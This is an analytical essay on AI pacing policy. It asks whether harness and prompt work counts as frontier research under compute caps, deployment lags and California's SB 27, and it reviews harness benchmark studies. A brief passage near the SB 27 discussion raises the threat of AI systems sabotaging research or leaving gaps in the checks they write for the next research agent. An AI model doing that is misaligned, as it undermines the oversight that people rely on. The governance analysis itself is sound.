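The gap left by a training-only rule would matter most if governments halted training. In a 2026 argument about proposed bans on new data centres, capability is described as a stack of six layers. The bottom three are pre-training, post-training and inference scaling, which means using more computing power for each answer. The next two are agent harnesses and context engineering, which means choosing the prompts, instruction files and retrieved text that the model sees. (The broad definition of a harness includes context engineering.) The top layer is the digital environment, which companies are gradually redesigning to make it easier for agents to use.

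A ban on new data centres would constrain the bottom three layers and leave the others largely free to improve. Developers could still write tools, test prompts and add checks without changing a model's weights. Most of this work involves editing text files and ordinary code, which takes far less compute than training a frontier model.

Checking an agent's work is one way the layers above the model can substitute for a better model. Suppose an agent gets half its jobs right and a reliable set of tests identifies every failure. Retrying the failed jobs once would raise the success rate to 75%, for at most about twice the cost. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is optimistic because a model that misunderstood a job once may well misunderstand it again.

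The stack argument comes from a supporter of a moratorium, who has several doubts about how much progress it would fail to stop. The largest gains from prompts and harnesses may come early, in which case a fixed model's effective capability might only double or triple rather than grow tenfold. Testing harnesses also uses inference, so scarce computing power would slow the work. Teams of agents use a lot of computing power, and the author's attempts to run them had produced limited success and "considerable chaos". If such teams need smarter models to work well, a halt to training would hold them back indirectly. This last doubt depends on how good the models are when the halt begins, so it weakens with each generation.

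Even with these doubts, the argument is a good reason not to equate a halt in training with a halt in progress. But it also implies that a halt covering harnesses would be almost impossible to enforce, because a harness can be a few hundred lines of code and satellites can't detect someone editing it. That may be too pessimistic about the leading AI companies, where inspectors could interview staff and audit computing records, but it is surely right about everyone else.

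### Whether every firm that writes prompts does frontier research

Taken literally, the whole-system view would count the online shop's programmers as frontier researchers, along with a dentist's receptionist who finds a better prompt for appointment letters. A cap on research that applied to them would be absurd, and trying to enforce it would leave a regulator no time to oversee companies like OpenAI.

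Supporters can answer that only large effects count. OpenAI uses a limit of this sort when it covers agents that represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". Because the comparison is with the frontier, a large gain for one shop may not count. If a new prompt raises the share of returns that the shop's agent handles correctly from 20% to 80%, the gain is huge for the shop, but the best agents elsewhere can do no more than before.

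A limit based on generality would also exclude the shop, because its prompt is useless to anyone with a different returns policy. A harness that made Claude better at all kinds of programming would count. So would a harness that improved every leading model, even if it came from a start-up that had never trained one. Supporters of the whole-system view should accept that result, even though the California and New York laws don't cover such a company. But generality can't be the only test, because it would exclude a harness built only to run AI training experiments, which is the kind that people who want to control the pace of automated AI research have most reason to worry about. A workable rule would have to include such harnesses explicitly.

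Small changes are also hard to judge, because a hundred successive improvements of 1% multiply to a factor of about 2.7, though none would look like frontier research. Anthropic's old rule handled this fairly well by calling for a new assessment after six months of accumulated enhancements, so no one had to judge each edit. Someone drafting a rule to limit harness work by its effect could likewise have the agent measured at intervals against an earlier version.

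This view works better for testing than for a cap on research. Testing can wait until the harness is finished, but a company that limits capability research to a fixed share of its computing power has to know whether ten thousand trial runs count towards that share before the runs begin. Developers usually can't tell how much a change to a harness will help until they have run the trials, and many changes won't help at all.

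## The view that computing power and destination decide

The third answer counts work as frontier research if it takes a meaningful share of an AI company's computing power and contributes to the company's own research or its next model. Ten thousand trial runs of a new harness use the same amount of computing power whether or not the harness turns out to be any good. The company can estimate that amount before the runs begin, and it usually knows who will use the result.

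This answer suits a research compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to making AI more capable. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives a reason for such a cap to cover research as well as training runs. If a rule only delayed training, researchers would keep finding better methods that they couldn't yet use. Rivals could steal those methods, and progress could come in a burst once regulators approved the next run. Delaying training would do even less to hold back a better harness, because a company can use it immediately, without a training run.

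### What counts as a capabilities activity

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, November 2026) proposes a definition for use in laws or voluntary commitments. The definition has to meet three requirements. A large cut in the computing power used for capabilities activities should slow AI progress a lot. This should remain true even if companies rearrange or relabel their work to stay out of the category. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

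A simple rule that counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies can spend the rest of their computing on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their definition can be read as the simple rule with exceptions, including outside access, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If it proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping one or both of the last two exceptions and counting that work as capabilities too.

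People who hold this view don't expect the category of frontier AI research to match the work that improves AI, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy. Since some projects will be misclassified, they would rather include one that doesn't speed up AI progress than miss one that does.

This is sensible because wrongly including a harmless project causes a fixed loss, while wrongly excluding a whole type of work does more damage as companies learn to exploit the gap. Suppose a company uses 10 million GPU-hours in two weeks (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) and may use 15% of them, or 1.5 million, for capabilities activities. Wrongly including a harmless project of 20,000 GPU-hours would take up a little over 1% of that allowance. But if the rule wrongly excluded a whole type of work, the company could move in any research it could plausibly relabel as that type.

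Westover and Sheffield also think it matters little how the definition classifies an activity that uses only a very small part of total computing. A cap works by limiting computing, so moving such an activity from one category to another hardly changes how tight the cap is, and experts can save their time for the large cases.

For harnesses, this makes the method important. An engineer who rewrites Claude Code's instructions by hand and tries them on twenty tasks uses almost no computing power, so the classification hardly matters. If she has a model propose thousands of edits and test each one on hundreds of tasks, the same kind of improvement takes a lot of computing power, though the harness could end up equally good either way.

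The result then depends heavily on what counts as one activity. If fifty teams each spend 0.2% of the company's computing on harness tests, each project looks negligible, but together they use 10%. Applying the principle fairly would require adding up similar projects before calling any of them small. Small shares also grow in absolute terms. In the scenario that the economist Li Gan uses to study these caps, a company's computing doubles every six months, so a team with a constant 0.2% could run twice as many tests six months later.

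### The exemption for narrow product development

To stay outside the cap, most harness work would have to qualify as narrow product development. In the ordinary sense, that means work that improves a particular product without making AI systems more capable in general, such as a billing page, a clearer display of the agent's edits, or a connection to a customer's calendar. A harness for checking insurance claims would probably qualify too, even if it took many test runs to get right, because it would be of little use in AI research.

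A general coding harness is much harder to fit into the exemption for narrow products. It is certainly a product, and Anthropic sells one, but "narrow" must exclude some products. A tool that helps with almost any programming, including the programming that goes into training models, is a natural candidate for exclusion. The requirement that the definition survive relabelling is another reason not to exempt it. If selling a tool were enough to exempt the work on it, a company could sell its research tools to a few customers and remove their development from the total.

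When a company uses substantial computing power to develop a harness that its own researchers also use, Westover and Sheffield's principles favour counting the work as capability research, because the harness helps research and they want doubtful cases included. Their principles are less decisive about a general coding harness that the company sells but keeps away from its own researchers. Work on that harness would improve what the company's deployed agents can do, and customers at other AI companies might use it for their research, but the company's own next model would not directly benefit. Experts who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether that work is narrow.

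Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs such as computing are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they seem "fairly easy to game". Harness work is an obvious way to game them, since a coding harness is both a product and a research tool. Westover and Sheffield's fallback, which is to drop the product exemption, would remove the temptation to do this. But work on every billing page would then draw on the same allowance as model training, which seems hard to justify unless companies abuse the exemption badly.

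### Sorting a whole company's computing

Capping the share of computing used for capabilities activities requires a definition of those activities and an account of everything else the chips do. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a regular published breakdown of each company's computing, checked by outside auditors. The company would log every job's GPU-hours and other details, such as who ran it and on what data. For each use of a model, it would also record whether the result feeds into training. People and AI systems would then classify the jobs, and the company would convert hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit before adding them up.

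Larsen and Dean illustrate the breakdown with figures for two invented companies, one with no limit and one that has moved computing power away from capability research.

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into capabilities | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
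| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips, including spares and new racks not yet in use | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds back into capabilities counts towards the capabilities total, which therefore falls from 66% to 20%. This covers cases where the company trains on customers' sessions directly or on a model's paraphrases of them. A company that served a million customers mainly to collect training material could not report all that computing as customer service.

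The breakdown also covers ordinary product work, which the AI Futures Project's earlier example left out. It counts such work as other research and development, provided the work adds little to capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They think this delay most likely would not be enough by itself, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

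Harness work falls into several categories in this scheme. Computing used to run Claude Code for customers counts as serving customers, and Larsen and Dean give this as an example. When a company's own staff run coding agents, the computing is internal inference, which the company must divide between capabilities and safety. Test runs for a new harness are also internal inference, because the company is running the model for its own purposes.

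Whether those test runs count as capabilities computing depends on how one reads the definition. Larsen and Dean define it as computing with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also helps safety. If a better agent is a more capable one, harness tests clearly qualify. But their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable AIs, and internal inference that serves these purposes. A checklist or a new search tool isn't data, and it isn't quite an algorithm as machine-learning researchers usually use the word. Using the finished harness to write training code is easier to classify than the tests that produced it, because it is clearly internal inference that serves training.

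The wording also changes from category to category. "Any positive" effect is enough for capabilities computing, but other research may have "minimal" spillovers into capabilities, and the safety part of internal inference must have no "significant" spillovers. If a harness edit makes the company's researchers 0.1% faster, the effect is positive but minimal, and few people would call it significant, so the company could defend either classification. Internal inference also has no product part, so an in-house agent that repairs the billing page would count as safety computing merely because it doesn't advance capabilities.

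Larsen and Dean acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They say the exact definition isn't very important as long as companies can't use internal computing outside the capabilities category to greatly advance capabilities. Like Westover and Sheffield, they accept some misclassification and care most about closing large loopholes. The two pairs differ mainly in how they treat doubtful projects. Under Westover and Sheffield's approach, such a project needs an exemption, and product work is explicitly exempt. Larsen and Dean classify each job by its likely effect on capabilities, regardless of whether it is labelled product work.

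### How Anthropic divides its computing

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, tracks how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee its agents. It includes a snapshot of all three, and Anthropic said it would expect the numbers to shift if AI companies coordinated on pacing. Anthropic said it included computing power because this is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

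A 2026 Anthropic filing describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which Anthropic directs among research, model development, serving customers and internal use (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Running Claude Code for customers clearly counts as serving customers, and an Anthropic engineer's use of it to fix a bug counts as internal use. But ten thousand test runs of a new version could reasonably count as research, model development or internal use. An observer can't determine the category from which chips did the work, because the same chips could test a harness in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon.

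Financial accounts give a rough idea of how much computing might count as capability research. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure is at best an upper limit on capability research, since it could include safety work, staff use of agents and idle chips, and perhaps free use of the company's products. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company without pacing devotes a roughly similar share of its computing, 79%, to uses other than serving customers.

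Gan's own model assumes a simpler division, with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. It has no category for product development, and Gan describes capability research as training stronger models and testing better methods. Harness tests would presumably count as testing better methods, even when the company meant to sell the result.

### A coding harness in GPU-hours

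A hypothetical project shows how these definitions apply. A team at an AI company wants to improve a coding harness and runs 10,000 tests at 2 GPU-hours each. An in-house agent builds a billing page for the new version. The company then sells the harness, and customers use 350,000 GPU-hours while classifiers check their sessions for misuse. The company's own engineers use the harness to work on the code that trains its next model. The company then trains that model on logs from a tenth of the customers' use. The whole project uses 500,000 GPU-hours.

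| Step | GPU-hours | Share of project | Category under Larsen and Dean's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the harness | 20,000 | 4% | Capabilities, if a better harness is a capability gain |
| Build the billing page | 5,000 | 1% | Other research and development |
| Serve customers without using the logs for training | 315,000 | 63% | Serving customers |
| Serve customers whose logs the company trains on | 35,000 | 7% | Customer use that feeds back into capabilities |
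| Check sessions for misuse | 25,000 | 5% | Safeguards |
| Use the harness on the company's training code | 40,000 | 8% | Capabilities |
| Train the next model on the logs | 60,000 | 12% | Capabilities |

The capabilities total is 155,000 GPU-hours, or 31% of the project. If the harness tests count as product work instead, the capabilities total falls to 135,000, or 27%. Most of it comes from what the company does after finishing the harness. If the company never trained on the logs, the project would shrink to 440,000 GPU-hours, and capabilities would make up 60,000 of them, just under 14%.

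Westover and Sheffield's principles give much the same result. The billing page is narrow product development, and ordinary customer use stays out of the total because they want to preserve outside access. The tests would count unless the company could show that a general coding harness is a narrow product, which would be hard once its own engineers were using the harness to train the next model. Westover and Sheffield would also have good reason to count the customer sessions that the company trains on, because otherwise the company could generate some of its training data outside the cap.

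The company may serve its customers in August and decide in October to train on their sessions. Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a report every two weeks, so the 35,000 GPU-hours would first appear as customer service, and the company would have to revise the August figures to keep the record accurate. A simpler rule would make the company decide beforehand which sessions it might use and count those from the start. That would overstate the total if the company ended up not training on some of them, but Westover and Sheffield prefer that kind of mistake.

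If the project belonged to the company that uses 10 million GPU-hours in two weeks, the harness tests would take 0.2% of the company's computing, so their classification would barely affect a 15% cap. If the team automated its search and ran a million tests, they would take 2 million GPU-hours, more than the company's whole allowance of 1.5 million. The company could run them as product work but not as capability research. At that scale, Larsen and Dean's remark that the exact definition isn't very important no longer holds for harnesses, unless the scheme's safeguard against large loopholes already puts the tests in the capabilities category.

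### Small experiments with large effects

The main objection to measuring research by its computing is that a cheap experiment can produce a large gain. A cap limits how many GPU-hours go into research, and a good research harness gets more out of each one. In Gan's model, the two effects appear as separate terms:

pace of research = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the company's total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F, and ε determines how strongly research responds to computing power. Gan sets ε at one half, so halving the research share slows research to about 71% of its former pace. With the same ε, cutting the share from 66% to 20%, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would slow research to about 55% of its former pace.

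The model makes productivity depend only on how capable the AI is, but a better harness would also raise productivity. A harness that made the same AI 82% more productive at research would cancel the slowdown completely, since 0.55 × 1.82 is about 1. The tests that led to it might have used 0.2% of the company's computing. One harness may be unlikely to bring a gain that large, but several smaller gains would add up, and the cap would not restrict tests that use so little computing.

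Westover and Sheffield's principle that such activities are negligible is sound as a judgment about computing use. It supports their first requirement only if progress depends mostly on work that uses a lot of computing. Where a few hundred small runs can find an important improvement, an activity can use a negligible share of the company's computing and still greatly affect the pace of research.

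Defenders of the cap can reasonably reply that it should be compared with what the company would have done without one. If its engineers would have found the same harness anyway, the cap still slows research. A discovery that took little computing to make also takes computing to exploit. In the invented project, the engineers' own use of the harness took twice as many GPU-hours as the tests did, and all of that use counts. The cap loses its effect only to the extent that it causes *extra* harness progress, for example by leading researchers who can no longer get chips to work on harnesses instead. Some of that would surely happen, but whether it would offset much of the slowdown is an empirical question that the accounting can't answer.

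Other rules, such as a deployment lag, could cover some of what a cap misses. The AI Futures Project proposed a lag of perhaps nine months for models used in AI research. A lag could stop a company from using its newest model to improve a research harness even if the job took only ten GPU-hours, so the small amount of computing would no longer be a reason to leave the status of harness work undecided. Overall, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as similar to lags or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed.

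Leicht would also use speed limits, which would allow only a certain amount of progress at a time, in sequence with input limits and safety requirements. A speed limit could count a gain from a better harness even if finding it took little computing power, but regulators would then have to measure the progress of the whole agent.

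## California's SB 27 and its definition of frontier AI research

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California on 7 December 2026. The bill would combine a research compute cap, a deployment lag and a power to impose speed limits. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. As of 9 December, the legislature had not yet considered the bill, and the new session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

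In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's main provisions and criticise several. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, so they are not neutral. One of them, Alek Westover, also co-wrote the definition of "capabilities activities" that treats narrow product development as an exception. Their summary paraphrases the provisions, but a court would work from the exact words, so any close reading of its wording is provisional.

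### Who and what the bill covers

In Lifland and colleagues' summary, frontier AI research and development includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The summary does not mention harnesses. The closest item is "running AI agents", but that involves using a harness rather than building a better one.

The bill's main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, counting both computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This compute threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, California's existing transparency law. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving AI companies but didn't name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

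The spending test depends on what counts as frontier research, so whether harness work counts could affect which companies the bill covers. A company that spends $900 million a year on training and experiments and another $200 million on harnesses for its largest models would pass the $1 billion mark only if harness work counts. This would matter for a company near that mark, but probably not for OpenAI or Google. A start-up that builds harnesses and has never trained a large model fails the second test however much it spends.

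From 1 April 2027, a very large frontier developer could use no more than a fixed percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research. The bill doesn't yet specify that percentage or the length of the deployment lag, which would begin on the same date and apply to any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The lag starts at the last change to a model's weights. During the lag, the developer may train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve frontier AI architectures (the designs of the networks) or training processes.

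The California Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap and the lag every quarter, Focal News reports. From July 2027, the office could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing limits.

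### Four kinds of harness work

How the bill treats a harness depends on who will use it, which model runs in it and what happens to the results. The table applies Lifland and colleagues' summary to four cases, assuming the company and the model are both large enough for the bill to cover.

| Case | Research compute cap | Deployment lag |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a harness for customers | Unclear | Ordinary tests appear to be permitted evaluation |
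| Testing a harness for the company's own researchers | Probably counts, but the wording leaves room for argument | Practice tasks appear to be permitted; real research does not |
| Running a new model in an old harness to do research | Counts | Prohibited until the lag ends |
| Changing the harness after the weights are final | Depends on what the harness is for | Does not restart the lag |

The wording is clearest about a new model doing research in an old harness. If Anthropic finished a model in May and had it run training experiments in last year's Claude Code, the company would be running an agent to do frontier research, regardless of the harness's age. The computing would count towards the cap, and the lag requirement would forbid the work.

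It is nearly as clear that a later harness change does not restart the lag. Suppose the lag is six months and a model's weights last change on 1 May 2027. The company may use the model for research from 1 November. If it releases a much better harness on 1 October, that date stays the same, but if it fine-tunes the model that day, the new version has to wait until 1 April 2028. (The company could presumably still use a saved copy of the May version from November.) This gives developers a reason to improve the harness during the wait, so that the model can start research with six months of harness improvements.

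Tests of a customer harness are harder to classify. Ten thousand trial runs of a new version of Claude Code are experiments in the ordinary sense, and they involve running agents. But the summary doesn't settle the original dispute over whether such experiments are *frontier AI research*.

The lag is less of a problem as long as the company only tests the agent, because evaluation is a permitted use. But developers can also have the new model propose changes to its own harness, as Zhang and colleagues did in *Self-Harness*, and then the model is doing some of the development. The ban on materially improving architectures or training processes probably doesn't apply, because a harness is neither in the usual sense of those terms. A regulator who objected would have to show that the model was automating frontier AI research, which depends on whether harness work is research.

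The tests look much more like frontier research when the harness is meant for the company's own researchers. The lag then depends on what the company does with the results. Suppose the company tests a new model by having it speed up some training code. If the company measures the improvement and throws the code away, it has evaluated the model, but if it adopts the code, it may have used the model's output to materially improve a training process. The computing is the same either way, and the company might not decide whether to adopt the code until it sees how good the code is.

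A company could also have its newest model write a research harness and then run an older model in it. The older model may do research because its lag is over, and its computing counts towards the cap. A regulator would probably have a good case that the newest model broke the rule, because writing tools for automated research seems close to automating research, even though a harness isn't an architecture or a training process. If the rule allowed this, a new model could speed up research considerably without running an experiment itself.

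Lifland and colleagues call the bill's definition of the lag good but somewhat vague, and think it might need to be more specific to be enforceable. For example, using a new model to repair a billing page is not frontier research, but it isn't evaluation, customer service or safety work either. The company would have to wait if the bill's list of permitted uses is complete, but could go ahead if the bill forbids only research uses. Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill's penalties, and would have to persuade a court of one reading or the other unless legislators or regulators clarified the bill first.

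### Why the boundary matters differently for a cap and a lag

A lag can forbid a harness project that is too small to matter under a cap, but it doesn't restrict people or older models. A million harness tests on a year-old model could use up a company's whole research allowance under the cap, but the lag would clearly allow them.

elifland and romeo, whose comparison of the two policies appeared two weeks before the bill, expect a cap to slow research immediately and a lag to have more long-term and structural benefits. (The first username belongs to Eli Lifland, so the comparison and the analysis of SB 27 are not independent judgments.) They count two versions of a lag. One requires AI research to use models of at least a certain age, and the other allows newer models if they are no more capable than the ones the company had at that time. SB 27 takes the first approach, which is easier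 to apply to harnesses. A date on which the weights last changed doesn't depend on the harness, whereas testers would have to choose one to compare capabilities.

The AI Futures Project found a similar difference when it modelled its August proposals. Limits on the age of models allowed faster progress than limits on computing at lower capability levels, and slower progress at higher ones. That makes sense, because a ban on using new models for research has little effect when they aren't much help with it. As models improve, a company loses more by keeping its best one out of its research harness, so it matters more to the company whether harness work is allowed.

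Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking internal deployment over moving computing power away from research. According to elifland and romeo, he mostly discusses this as part of a system based on risk assessments. The harness would matter in such a system even if work on it never counted as research, because what an agent can reach and do without approval affects how dangerous it is to use inside the company.

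Some of the AI Futures Project's arguments for age limits also support a focus on internal use. Delaying companies' internal use of new models would postpone when AI systems could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves. The public would probably get new models before companies used them for their own research. The delay would have the largest effect if AI was about to speed up research dramatically, so people who doubt this would have less reason to object. The worry about sabotage applies to harness work too, because a model that writes the checks for the next research agent could leave a gap in them without changing any weights.

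There is also some evidence for putting more weight on computing. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives AI too much credit, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments. After adjusting for that, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, which he thinks favours rules that restrict research computing. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

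software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Research labour includes work by both people and AI. Halving it would slow progress to about 68% of its former pace, and halving computing would slow it to about 73%. The formula also gives a rough idea of how much of a slowdown a better harness could offset. If a lag halved a company's effective research labour by forcing it to use older models, a harness that doubled the remaining labour's productivity would cancel the slowdown. People and older models could still build that harness during the lag.

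If a cap cut the research share of computing from 66% to 20%, progress would fall to about 58% of its former pace, and labour would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to make up the loss. Gan's model, which gives productivity more influence, required an improvement of only 82%. Neither figure is a forecast. SB 27's cap also counts the computing that runs research agents, so it could reduce AI labour as well as experiments, and a harness would have to make up a larger loss.

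Lifland argues that even a lag would require sorting a company's computing into categories. Verifying almost any limit on research inputs, including a delay on internal deployment, requires verified compute disclosure, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean would have companies record which model each internal job used and any AI research jobs it launched. Those records would help an auditor find a new model starting training experiments, but would be less helpful if the model was editing a harness.

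SB 27 offers another way to detect gains that the accounting misses. Very large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and their use of computing, along with surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work. If a cheap harness made researchers twice as productive, the surveys should show it. The Office of Emergency Services could then respond with a speed limit, much as Leicht suggests, without first deciding whether the harness was research.

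### Criticism and replies

Lifland and colleagues mainly criticize the exemption for models below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Companies could use these models for AI research without any lag, and possibly without counting the computing towards the cap. Training methods are probably improving fast enough that a new model below the threshold can outperform the larger, older models that a lag of several months would allow. Good harnesses would make this loophole more useful because they can get more work out of a small model. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

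Their other main worry is that the bill will be too weak and come too late. They think it could gain about a year if things go very well. But one member of the group has a median estimate of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, only a month after the limits would begin, and the others expect one later that year. An April start would be very quick for legislation, and the eventual cap and lag may be weak.

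Lifland and colleagues also think companies could manipulate how they measure computing. The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company gives 20% of its chip time to training, 10% to harness tests and 70% to customers. Training runs the chips at 40% of their peak speed, while harness tests and customer use run them at 10%. If the company multiplies chip time by peak speed, training and harness tests make up 30% of the total. If it counts the operations the chips actually performed, they make up about 56%. The choice of method could therefore matter more than whether harness tests count as research.

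Developers could also get around the limits through outside firms. A start-up could use a very large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the computing would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that the results would get back to the developer. Harnesses would be easy to pass back because they are ordinary software that the start-up could sell or publish.

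Independent verification of the monthly reports wouldn't become mandatory until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. A company would therefore initially decide for itself which harness projects were research, with little outside checking. Fines could reach $1 million or an unspecified percentage of global annual revenue, whichever was greater, for each violation and each day. Lifland and colleagues worry that these penalties might be too weak.

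People at AI companies have started to respond, mostly in a personal capacity. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Jason Wolfe supports the bill based on what he has heard, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support it. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who has worked at OpenAI, supports other parts of the bill but worries about capping a fraction of a company's computing. Lifland and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently discussed a deployment lag, which he called a "waiting period", but that isn't the same as endorsing SB 27. Microsoft called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research in a paper about AI governance generally, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

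Mowshowitz endorses the bill, though he says that a year ago he would have opposed endorsing a similar one for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk of doing nothing is greater, because AI systems that improve themselves could be less than a year away. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said competition stops companies from adopting even the safety practices they already know about. These are good arguments for acting quickly, but they don't help a company decide how to classify a harness test.

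Congress could also block much of the bill. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced it. If it passed in that form, the boundary between model and harness would matter legally in a second way, because California might argue that limits on harness work regulate the software around a model and not the model's development. It would be much harder to argue this for the cap as a whole, since training is the first thing it covers.

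## How much a harness adds when the model stays fixed

In Gan's model, a harness would have to make AI research 82% more productive to cancel a cut in research computing from 66% to 20%. Whether that is a realistic worry depends on how much a new harness can add to a model that already has a decent one. Studies from 2026 report results ranging from no gain to scores that more than doubled. Much of the disagreement comes from each study's baseline, how much computing each harness used, and whether the test tasks were really new.

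### Three designs on one set of questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three harness designs and registered predictions before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest design, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting in a single loop. In planner-actor-rater, the same model plans the work, does it and reviews it in three separate roles. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without any tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Starace planned to run five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times in each harness.

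The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst harness. It excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's servers.

| Model | Gap at Level 1 | Gap at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that the gap would shrink as models improved. Among the Claude models it did shrink on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. The choice of harness made little difference to GPT-5.5, also a leading model. So a stronger model doesn't reliably need less help from its harness, and differences between model families look at least as important as differences in strength.

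The 28-point figure for Opus falls to 14 if the failed connections count as wrong answers. ReAct also had a full web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the other two designs shared. In Starace's statistical model, Opus gained about equally from those two designs, so the difference in tools may explain a good part of the gap.

The comparison is cleaner for Gemini. With the same tools at Level 2, it answered 86% of the questions correctly using planner-then-executor, at about $0.23 per correct answer, and 75% using planner-actor-rater, at about $0.41. However, Starace ran every model with extended reasoning turned off, and a separate planning step may help a model less if it already plans before it answers.

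### The same accuracy for a hundredth of the cost

In a 2026 analysis, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used existing results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost. They mostly compared one general-purpose harness with harnesses built for particular benchmarks. In the strongest cases, switching harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch equals roughly two years of progress.

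Switching to the specialised harness consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, but on GAIA it helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues found that, after accounting for the benchmark and the price, the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did.

By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Both results could be right, because that analysis used raw scores, which don't improve when a harness gives the same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost.

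Gundlach and colleagues also point out that their results are relative to one general-purpose harness, so a worse baseline would have made every alternative look better. The specialised harnesses may be overfitted to quirks of their own benchmarks, and the data can't show whether harnesses have been improving over time.

### Letting a model rewrite its own harness

*Self-Harness*, by Zhang and colleagues, shows more about how quickly somebody could improve a harness than differences between finished harnesses do, because it automates the improvement. They started with a short prompt and basic tools for files and the command line, then repeatedly ran tasks, sorted the failures, proposed edits and kept those that passed. The model read a summary of the failures, grouped by cause (one group might contain runs in which it kept exploring and never wrote the required file), and aimed each edit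 at one cause. The software tested every edit on those tasks and on a second set whose records the model never saw. The next round started from a harness that combined the successful edits.

In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to write a program to extract data. It wrote the program, ran into errors while editing it, deleted it and stopped. One of the harness edits it later proposed added a warning after any failed tool call, telling the model to create missing files immediately. With the revised harness, the model rebuilt the program, fixed it and checked the output. Another model, MiniMax M2.5, proposed that after 50 tool messages the harness tell the model to stop repeating itself and take the smallest remaining step. A programmer could have written either edit in a few minutes, but only after reading through the failures.

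The table shows pass rates on the second set of tasks, before and after. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, and AppWorld consists of jobs that involve several apps.

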